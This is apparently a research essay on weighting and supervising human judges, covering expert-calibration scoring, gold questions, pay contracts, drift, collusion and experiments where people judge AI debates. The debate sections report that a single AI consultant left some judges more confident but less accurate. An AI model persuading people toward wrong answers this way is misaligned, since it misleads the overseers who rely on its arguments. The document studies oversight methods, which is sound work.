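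For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below, respectively. Some questions are calibration questions, which work like gold questions. The organiser has the answers or will get them later, but the experts don't know them.

Over many questions, the true value should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, between the low and middle values 45 percent, between the middle and high values 45 percent, and above the high value 5 percent. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fell in each interval and p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares, the mismatch over n calibration questions is

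D = 2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose that, over ten questions, 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values fall in expert A's four intervals. A's score is 0.68. Expert B's ranges are too narrow, so the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, and B's score is 0.002.

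The information score rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's probabilities with a spread-out background distribution that covers everyone's estimates:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the background probability of each interval. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an even background, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23 and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score. If A always gives the wider range and B the narrower one, A still gets about 75 times B's weight, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. The model then gives no weight to experts below a calibration cut-off, which is set to give the combined forecast the best score. Often only one expert is left. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke,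 2017) examined 33 studies, and in at least 12 of them the weighted forecast was simply the best expert's forecast.

The last step averages the experts' probability distributions, not each expert's three numbers. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the numbers gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps some probability on both original ranges.

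### Do the weights work on new questions?

The classical model beat equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, but this comparison used the same questions that set the weights, which favours the model. Researchers disagree about how well it performs on new questions. Organisations usually ask experts about things nobody can measure, so researchers have to test the weights on calibration questions they left out when setting them.

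Colson and Cooke report that critics who left out one question at a time got weaker results for performance weights. Clemen found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads and another gives it 0.2, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts are equally wrong, so they should have equal weight, and the combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast becomes 0.68 for heads, and the analyst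 tests it on the tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, the forecast shifts towards tails and is tested on the head. The bias is real, but this example exaggerates it because the two experts are equally bad.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80 percent of the calibration questions, tested them on the other 20 percent, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. The choice of 80 percent helped performance weights somewhat. When 20 to 40 percent of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weights did better in only 19 or 20 of the original 33 studies, which is not statistically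 significant.

These wins also depend on how the researchers scored the forecasts. The score multiplies calibration by information. On new questions, performance weights did worse on calibration, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither figure is bad. Performance weights won because their ranges were much more informative. Someone who needs a range that almost certainly contains the truth has less reason to prefer performance weights.

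Anyone who wants a single best estimate can use a simpler comparison. Cooke and colleagues measured how far each method's estimates were from the truth and averaged these errors using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous errors. The table sets the error from averaging the experts' middle values at 100.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' middle values | 100 |
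| Middle value of the equally weighted distributions | 68 |
| Middle value of the performance-weighted distributions | 61 |

Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, neither of which requires calibration questions. Unequal weights reduced the remaining error by about 11 percent.

Ordinary averages of the same errors make the differences look much larger. Cooke (2025) reports that averaging middle values gave an average error of about 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. Averages like these come mostly from a few extreme misses. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) warns that with such errors, an average may never stabilize, however many forecasts it includes.

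To test the further objection that an expert may outperform others through luck or a good day, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were only luck, a real panel's average calibration score would beat 95 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Some experts were therefore consistently better within a single session, although nobody in these studies checked whether they would still be better a year later.

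Weights can be imprecise even when experts really differ. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the researchers recalculated the experts' weights using every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. An organisation with so few calibration questions would be wise to keep several experts in the average.

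Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the favourable analyses. However, an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, who wrote the testing software, also favoured performance weights in 45 of 62 studies. The method probably improves on equal weights for panels like these, but it would help less with better judges. About three quarters of the experts on these panels were so badly calibrated that chance is an unlikely explanation.

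### Contribution weights and select crowds

A judge's own accuracy isn't the same as what that judge adds to a group. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed in 2015 to measure the second directly. For each past question, the organisation calculates the error of the group's average forecast with and without a given judge:

contribution = error without the judge − error with the judge

It averages this over many questions, drops everyone whose contribution is zero or negative, and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

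For example, suppose three judges estimate the probability that an AI answer is correct at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and it is correct. The average of their estimates is 0.6, which has a Brier score of 0.16.

| Judge's forecast | Average without this judge | Brier score without this judge | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

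The judge who said 0.6 leaned the right way but added nothing, because the group's forecast would have been 0.6 without them. The method also gives less credit to judges who duplicate one another. If a fourth judge had also said 0.9, each of the two who said 0.9 would have contributed only 0.05. Log-odds weights don't account for this duplication. Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events, and found that they outperformed both a simple average and weights based on individual accuracy. But a judge's contribution depends on who else is in the group, so the organisation has to recalculate it when the group changes.

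A select crowd is simpler still. The organisation ranks judges by past accuracy, selects a small group from the top, and gives their judgments equal weight in an average. Mannes, Soll and Larrick recommended this in 2014, after finding that a group of about five did well in simulations and across 90 existing datasets. The test scores determine only who is in the group, so small differences between scores don't affect the weights within it.

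Select crowds are most useful when weak judges share a bias. Suppose ten good judges have random errors with a variance of 1 and ten weak judges have random errors with a variance of 4. The table gives the expected squared error of the average, first with no bias and then with every weak judge scoring one point too high on average.

| Judges in the average | No shared bias | Weak judges share a bias |
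|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Five of the good judges | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Five at random | 0.50 | 0.79 |

If errors are only random, averaging all the judges is more accurate than averaging even a perfectly chosen five, because the weak judges still help to cancel noise. If the weak judges share a bias, leaving them out nearly halves the error. In the last row, past scores don't help identify the better judges, so the small crowd has the disadvantages of a small sample and no better judges on average.

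Wang and colleagues' results with peer scores fit this pattern, since choosing the top forecasters helped most in the MIT data, where the crowd was often wrong. The Good Judgment Project went further than any of these methods. Colson and Cooke point out that relying on superforecasters amounts to giving 98 percent of participants a weight of zero.

### When to use unequal weights

Equal weights are a sensible default because they need no test data and can't give a judge extra influence for a lucky test score. Before replacing them, an organisation should calculate shrunken weights and see how often they would change the panel's answer. With three judges, a weighted vote can differ from a majority vote only if the best judge's weight exceeds the other two combined. Accuracies of 80, 70 and 70 percent give weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, so weighting never changes the answer. At 90, 70 and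 70 percent, the best judge always decides, which raises the panel's accuracy from 87 to 90 percent.

If the answers would change, the organisation should compare the two methods on gold questions that it did not use to set the weights, looking only at the items on which the methods disagree. In the panel with one judge at 90 percent and four at 60, following the best judge would change the answer on about 21 of 100 items, and about 16 of the changes would be right. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split that favourable to the best judge would occur about 1 percent of the time. If the best judge's true accuracy were 70 percent, the changes would be right on about 13 items and wrong on about 14, and the organisation should stay with the majority.

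A reasonable rule is to use unequal weights only if they change a fair number of answers and most of those changes prove correct on fresh items. This is most likely when judges differ widely in accuracy and each has a long record, ideally on at least a hundred questions with known answers. If such questions are scarce, the organisation can estimate accuracy from agreement between judges, but errors the judges share will then distort the weights as well as the vote. Without a good record of either kind, it can still remove people who do no better than guessing and count everyone else equally. These methods do not suit questions of value, because judges would lose weight merely for holding unusual views.

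The comparison may also show that one judge nearly always decides the outcome. In the example with a judge at 90 percent, the organisation pays four other people for verdicts that never change the answer. It would do better to give them other items and have the best judge check the difficult ones.

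## Supervising judges at work

A judge who passes an entry test may later get tired, lose interest or pick up a bad habit. If the organisation finds out only at the end, it has paid for verdicts it can't use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid 41 crowd workers to say whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, then had to discard the work of 23, which raised the cost from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and seemed more accurate, though the sample was too small to be sure.

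An organisation can catch bad work earlier by hiding gold questions among the ordinary items, showing judges some items twice, and giving some items to a second judge.

### Hidden gold questions

Gold questions are hard to find for preference data. If 55 percent of people prefer answer A, a judge who picks B may have thought about it carefully. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold question needs a nearly certain answer and must look like the ordinary items, so that judges can't save their effort for it. They use a reward model to estimate the probability P that people prefer one answer, and then calculate

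certainty = 2 × |P − 0.5|

A pair with P = 0.99 scores 0.98, and one with P = 0.55 scores 0.10. The organisation takes the highest-scoring pairs and has experts remove any doubtful ones. For the 10 percent of pairs it was most certain about, the reward model matched the recorded preference over 90 percent of the time on most of six preference datasets, one of which recorded GPT-4's ratings instead of people's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a simpler method for a subjective labelling task. The researchers ran a trial round and picked four examples on which people had agreed very strongly.

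Liu, Cai and colleagues tested whether it helps to disguise gold questions, using 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers, including two gold questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both gold questions right. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the other pairs. The rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular response. The table shows how often people chose correctly on the seven ordinary pairs.

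| Type of gold question | People who passed | People who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless judges somewhat better. But with 45 people per version and seven ordinary pairs each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Gold questions chosen because their answers are certain tend to be easy, so they test whether judges are paying attention but not whether they can handle difficult items. To test that, the organisation needs harder gold questions, such as convincing AI answers with planted errors.

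### Repeated items

An organisation can check a judge's consistency without knowing the correct answer by showing the judge the same pair twice, some time apart, and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also reversed the order of the two responses the second time. Without the reversal, a judge who always picks the response on the left looks perfectly consistent. Judges can be consistent and still disagree with one another. In that study, judges' ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale when a pair was repeated, but different judges' ratings of meaning had a correlation of just 0.45.

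Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend repeated items for preference data. They assume that a judge considers a share η of the items carefully and guesses on the rest. A careful judge may still change a verdict, with probability δ/2. Then

P(same verdict twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

P(agreement with an expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how strongly careful judges and the expert lean the same way. If each has a 70 percent chance of preferring the same answer, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. The next table applies these formulas to two judges, one careful on 95 percent of items and the other on 80 percent. The last column gives the number of checked items needed to tell them apart with a 5 percent risk of each kind of mistake.

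| Check | Expected match, careful on 95% | Expected match, careful on 80% | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion on close calls (c = 0.16) | 57.6% | 56.4% | about 18,000 |
| Gold questions that careful judges get right 99% of the time | 96.6% | 89.2% | about 120 |
| Repeats on which careful judges keep 99% of their verdicts | 96.6% | 89.2% | about 120 |
| Repeats on which careful judges keep 68% of their verdicts | 67.1% | 64.4% | about 3,300 |

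Checking judges' close calls against an expert's opinion is impractical. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that on three of four real datasets, even an ideal test, based on full knowledge of how the whole population would choose, would need 100 to 500 items per judge. An expert who had to check that many items could label the data instead.

Repeats work well only if careful judges rarely change their minds. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect this, and set δ at 0.02 in some of their simulations, as in the third row. Real judges can be much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of them, the figure used in the last row. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, barely more often than by chance. Some of this may be carelessness,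 but an organisation should measure how consistent its best judges are before it blames anyone for changing a verdict. Many lack the data to do this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeats. In one that did, a person gave the same AI answer scores of 87 and 54.

The bigger weakness is that a judge can be consistently wrong. The model treats bad work as guessing, so a judge who always prefers the answer with more bullet points would pass every repeated comparison, whichever answer was shown first. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) had each participant judge 20 of 1,800 scenarios twice and used the resulting consistency score as that person's weight. Such a scheme would give full weight to a judge who always chose the answer with more bullet points.

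Changing a verdict can also be a sign of learning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) points out that perfect consistency before and after a long labelling project would rule out any gain in competence. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts again, and their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores. They may have come to understand the task better or just to share a habit, and only items with known answers could show which.

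### Duplicate judging

A second judge can catch steady errors that repeats miss. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no items and err independently. They are both right on 64 percent of items and disagree on 32 percent. If a senior judge settles the disputes and is right 90 percent of the time, overall accuracy is

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.928

This is better than the senior judge would do alone, and it takes 2.32 verdicts per item. However, the senior judge may do worse on disputed items, because they are usually harder than average.

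Breast screening programmes in much of Europe use a similar procedure, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. If both readers miss a cancer, no one else checks the mammogram. In the example, if the judges make some of the same mistakes and are both wrong on 12 percent of items instead of 4 percent, they disagree on only 16 percent and overall accuracy falls to about 86 percent. A senior judge should therefore check a random sample of the items on which judges agree, as well as the disputed ones.

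### Paying for results

The two 2025 papers use a principal-agent model, with the developer as employer and the judge as worker. The judge knows the pay rule and chooses how much effort to make. The developer can't observe that effort and sees only whether the judge passed each of n checked items. More effort improves the data, but the judge dislikes both effort and unpredictable pay. The question is how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe effort.

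Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a bonus contract, which pays a fixed sum for reaching a pass mark, with a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. As the number of checks grows,

loss with a bonus contract ∝ 1 / √(n log n)

loss with a linear contract ∝ 1 / n

Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 cuts the loss by about 58 percent with a bonus for reaching a pass mark and by 75 percent with linear pay. No other contract reduces the loss at a faster rate than linear pay. The bonus is less effective because a judge who knows the pass mark will aim just above it. More checks make the result more predictable, so the judge can aim closer to the mark, but the judge still runs some risk of missing it and the developer has to compensate for that risk.

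In one example, a judge answers 50 gold questions, and the developer chooses between three pay schemes, each added to a base salary.

| Scheme | Average pay at 90% accuracy | Standard deviation of pay | Average pay at 94% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $146 for at least 45 right | $90 | $71 | $135 |
| $2 for each right answer | $90 | $4 | $94 |
| $22 for each right answer, minus $900 | $90 | $47 | $134 |

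The bonus strongly rewards improvement, but a judge who is right 90 percent of the time misses it 38 percent of the time through bad luck. Paying two dollars an answer is predictable but gives judges little reason to improve. The steeper linear scheme rewards improvement almost as much as the bonus, with a third less variation, but a bad week would reduce the judge's base salary.

Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the analysis of bonuses to other kinds of quality measurement and find the same rate. They accept that linear contracts have the better rate, but object that these contracts give the developer less clear control over effort than a pass mark, which keeps the judge's effort close to a chosen standard.

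Neither paper tests the two contracts against each other on real workers. Everyone in the Prolific experiment could earn a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that bonuses improve accuracy, though Liu, Cai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that rewards tied to gold questions made crowd workers more accurate. The models also assume that judges differ only in effort. A judge who tries hard but lacks the skill loses money under either contract and may leave.

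An organisation with plenty of gold questions should probably prefer linear pay, because a small difference in luck then makes only a small difference in pay. It should not pay judges for consistency on repeated questions, even though Liu, Wang and colleagues' contracts allow this. The easiest way to be consistent is to follow a crude rule, and judges would have months to discover one, as they would with pay based on peer prediction.

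### Accountability for method

Whether a judge gets an item right doesn't always reflect how carefully they worked, so an organisation can hold judges accountable for their method as well as their results. For example, someone who judges medical answers might have to open the cited source, copy the sentence that supports the dose and list any claims they couldn't check. A senior judge could inspect a sample of these notes even when nobody knows the correct verdict.

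Evidence that such requirements improve accuracy is limited. The MicroTalk experiments suggested that having to give reasons makes people more careful, but could not rule out other explanations. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studied how people read pairs of AI answers before choosing one. Rereading was more common among judges who agreed with each other, while switching between the answers at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. Neither habit would make a good target, because difficult items probably cause some of the switching, and a judge paid to reread can scroll through the text again without thinking.

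Paying judges for results suits short items for which the organisation has many gold questions. With long arguments, a judge might complete only a few items a day and one verdict is weak evidence about the judge, so holding judges accountable for their method is more suitable.

### Drift and fatigue

A judge with high average accuracy can still do poorly for part of a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, with 10 attention checks along the way. Average accuracy was 94.9 percent. One person was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse, passing 6 of the 10 checks. Another passed 8 checks but also got worse in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed so clearly, so the examples don't show how common the problem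 is. Because such declines can happen, an organisation should spread its gold questions over the whole session and compare the early results with the late ones.

Drift can also build up over weeks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The overall figure was 0.76, which would normally count as excellent, so anyone who calculated agreement only at the end would have missed the decline. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Speed was a poor warning sign, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches,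 when agreement was still high.

Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, but 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues regard this delay as the best predictor of agreement and suggest that university deadlines made the students spread out their work. But a delay shouldn't change the labels of people who work independently. The later batches had longer delays and probably more tired students. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of one another may also have been sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another.

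Judges can also shift their standards without becoming careless. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked examples of a rhetorical device in research papers as annoying or not. One gave the same label to 67 of 80 hidden repeats, which looks fairly steady. But the share of recent examples that this person called annoying rose from 5.6 percent in one batch to 10.0 percent in the next, labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, the change affected all groups of papers about equally, so comparisons between them remained fairly reliable. Organisations should also randomise the order of items and track how often each judge gives each verdict.

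### Collusion and undisclosed AI use

Judges can work together to identify gold questions. If everyone receives the same 20 gold questions but only two or three people receive each ordinary item, two judges who compare their lists will know that nearly every item they share is a gold question. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few tens to a hundred gold questions, because a small set is easier to attack. The organisation can also retire questions after a few months, and it can send some ordinary items to many judges so that they can't assume a shared item is a gold question.

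Undisclosed use of AI is probably more common than collusion. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The figure was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some cases. Nine of the survey's respondents had used AI to fill in parts of it. The paper also cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers used AI to produce text, and a study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using it for open-ended questions.

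All of these figures concern written answers, not verdicts. The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each reported by 64 percent of researchers who had noticed AI use. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection isn't yet feasible even for text. A verdict such as "A is better" has no style to examine, so AI use among judges is probably harder to detect. AI use also defeats the purpose of hiring people, since the developer could have bought the same verdict from an AI for much less.

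Gold questions chosen with a reward model do little to catch judges who copy their answers from AI, because other AI systems will probably get those questions right too. Some gold questions should be ones that popular AI models get wrong and careful people get right. A judge who keeps making the same mistakes as one model may be copying from it. But people and models also share misconceptions, so a supervisor should talk to the judge and look at how they work before acting. Clear rules about which uses of AI are allowed, such as translation, would make it easier for judges to be honest about using it.

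### Sending items to the right judge

Suppose one judge is right on 90 percent of medical items and 70 percent of legal ones, and another has the reverse scores. If the organisation randomly assigns each judge half the items of each kind, average accuracy is 80 percent. If it sends each item to the stronger judge for that subject, accuracy is 90 percent without any training or extra verdicts. The organisation needs gold questions in each subject to identify the stronger judge, and a short test can easily pick the wrong one, as the log-odds example showed.

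Software can do much of the matching. *Who Is a Better Matchmaker?* (Xi, Pi and colleagues, 2026) tested an algorithm that assigned judges to start-ups in a Harvard competition with over $500,000 in prizes. The judges rated how well each start-up suited their expertise, without knowing whether staff or the algorithm had made the match. Over 309 pairs, the algorithm's matches averaged 3.90 out of 5 and the staff's 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The algorithm took several hours, compared with a week for the staff.

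Xi and colleagues measured how suitable the matches seemed to the judges but did not measure how accurate the verdicts were. The two can differ, as with the cancer researchers who were no better at predicting replications in their own area. An organisation should also assign some items at random. If the best judges receive all the hardest items, their accuracy will look worse than their colleagues', and the organisation may misjudge whom to retrain.

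### Senior judges

Senior judges settle disputes, check samples of finished work and retrain people whose standards have slipped. Senior examiners at British examination boards have a similar role. They set the official marks for some answers in advance, and the boards mix these answers with the others that each examiner marks on screen. If an examiner's marks differ too much from the official ones, a more senior colleague goes over the mistakes before the examiner can continue.

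Hidden gold questions work only if their official marks are right. In the trial with British medical examiners, even the expert panel disagreed widely about the weak student, so these marks need the same independent checking as the answer key of an entry test.

Good judges do not necessarily make good supervisors. Accuracy matters for settling disputes, and experience in the subject may help too, since the experts in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* were more consistent with themselves than the non-experts (0.51 against 0.39, corrected for chance). However, supervisors mostly see items on which competent judges have already disagreed. Agreement with colleagues helps to identify good judges of ordinary items, but it doesn't show who will be right when the majority is wrong, so it is a poor basis for promotion.

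Teaching is a separate skill from judging, and experienced journal reviewers had no clear success as mentors. An organisation could test candidates for the senior role by giving them disputed items with known answers, along with the reasons on both sides. It could then randomly assign struggling judges to different candidates for retraining and compare the judges' accuracy on new gold questions. A precise comparison would need many judges per candidate, but even a rough one would be better than assuming the highest scorer can teach.

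Promotion also reduces the number of items a judge completes, because supervisors spend the day on other people's work. Supervisors need checking too, which Liu, Wang and colleagues raise as an objection to relying on experts. The simplest solution is to give senior judges hidden gold questions of their own.

### A sample schedule

The following schedule would suit a judge who handles about 400 new items a week. This is for a setting where a good judge gets 90 percent of the gold questions right and 70 percent is unacceptable. An organisation with harder items or weaker judges would need different thresholds.

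| When | Check | Threshold and action |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 20 gold questions, with feedback at the end; a senior judge reads 10 explanations | 6 or more errors: more training before the judge continues |
| Every week | 20 hidden gold questions spread over all sessions | 6 or more errors: 40 fresh gold questions within a few days |
| Follow-up | 40 fresh gold questions | 9 or more errors: retraining, and a second judge for recent items |
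| After retraining | Another 40 fresh gold questions | 9 or more errors: removal from this type of item |
| Every week | 20 repeats, in reversed order and at least a week old; 40 items also go to a second judge | Disputes go to a senior judge, who also checks 5 of the agreed items |
| Every six weeks | All 120 repeats, the share of each verdict, runs of identical verdicts, and early against late accuracy | A clear change, or much less consistency than colleagues: a senior judge reviews 20 recent items and talks to the judge |
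| Every three months | 40 difficult gold questions for each senior judge; a review of the answer key | Senior judges who do no better than ordinary ones return to ordinary judging |

The follow-up test protects good judges who have an unlucky week. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time has only a 1.1 percent chance of making six or more errors in a given week, but a 44 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. If the organisation removed people after one bad week, it would lose almost half of its good judges every year. With the follow-up test, fewer than 1 percent would be sent for retraining in a year.

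A judge whose accuracy has dropped to 70 percent has a 58 percent chance of failing the weekly check and a 93 percent chance of failing at least one check in three weeks. The follow-up test confirms the problem 89 percent of the time. The gold questions, repeats and second verdicts add about 20 percent to the verdicts the organisation pays for, not counting the senior judges' time. The organisation could use fewer repeats and second verdicts for judges with a long good record, but it should keep the gold questions, since these judges can still drift.

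The schedule allows a judge to be removed only for errors on questions with known answers. Low consistency, fast work or unusual verdicts should lead to a conversation with the judge, because each can have an innocent explanation.

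## How human judges cope with AI arguments

The evidence on screening, training, weighting and supervision comes mostly from forecasting, examining and crowdsourcing, where no opponent is trying to persuade the judge. Experiments in which people judge AI arguments are closer to what Irving and Askell proposed. People in these experiments generally judged better after hearing both sides than after hearing one, but the gains were modest. None of the experiments chose or weighted judges by their past accuracy.

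### A debate experiment with 507 people

Early results depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that, in earlier work from 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) then let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped judges in this setting. But a hidden text gives the debaters an artificial advantage, and later experiments have mostly used subjects that AI models know better than the judges do.

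The largest of these, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, appeared in October 2026 and used 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the groups that chose the true and false statements roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between two specific claims, each of which fitted one of the general statements. In the aircraft example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for research into them and concluded that they were not viable.

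Participants stated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy version, participants could question the consultant. Nobody judged more than one debate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

| Procedure | Before | After the AI arguments | After discussion |
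|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

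In the simple debate condition, 19 of the 92 people changed a wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the opposite. In consultancy, 16 of the 80 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The net change in accuracy was therefore about 19 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 36 points. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly.

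The final accuracy of 57.6 percent is still low and, with a margin of error of about ten points, isn't clearly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The group started below 50 percent because people who held the false general belief initially chose the right specific claim only 20 percent of the time. Debate raised their accuracy to 44 percent.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people who answered a different question on the same topic after the debate did about as well (58.4 percent). But that result wasn't significantly better than guessing either. Comparing the two debate conditions is also inconclusive, since the true difference could be more than ten percentage points in either direction.

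The task was also fairly simple, because someone who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers can work out which claim about American policy is true. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts check them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can correct a false factual belief, but weaker evidence that people can follow a long technical argument.

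### Voting, confidence and discussion

The voting results came from a new analysis of existing data. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate in different parts of the experiment into 72 artificial panels of three, then calculated how each panel would have voted. The panels never met, and nobody knew that their answer would count as a vote.

Most of the panels' improvement came from the debate. Across the three conditions that supplied the panels, the average person was right 48.5 percent of the time before the debate and 58.6 percent afterwards. If three judges are each right 58.6 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 63 percent of the time, almost exactly what the panels achieved. Voting therefore added about four points. Before the debate, the majority was right less often than the average person, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when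 each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The weighted vote used each person's stated confidence as their weight. If two people choose one answer with confidence of 40 and 35 and a third chooses the other with confidence of 80, the third person's answer wins. This seldom happens when most people report similar confidence, and weighting produced 47 correct panels compared with 45 for a simple majority, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is also not evidence for or against log-odds weights, which depend on accuracy rather than confidence.

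Judges' confidence helped to identify the more reliable verdicts. In the simple debate and human discussion conditions combined, 61 percent of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74 percent of those given with confidence of at least 75 and 75 percent of those at 85 or above. Verdicts at 85 or above made up 28 percent of the total. An organisation could accept these and send the rest to other judges, although one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

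Discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the human groups, two to four people talked by text chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Seven people dropped a correct answer and six adopted one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion had helped the crowd workers who could point to a rule that a partner had overlooked, but the judges in these groups had all read the same debate and were not allowed to look anything up, so they probably had little new evidence to offer one another. An organisation that weights judgments by confidence should record that confidence before judges talk.

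### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. They surveyed 650 people and picked as judges 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims such as "homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones". Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. The debaters could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, but the judges could not open the sources.

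| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The abstract's figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics are debate's lead over consultancy at the end. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant, and the lead among mainstream judges is so large mainly because consultancy made them worse.

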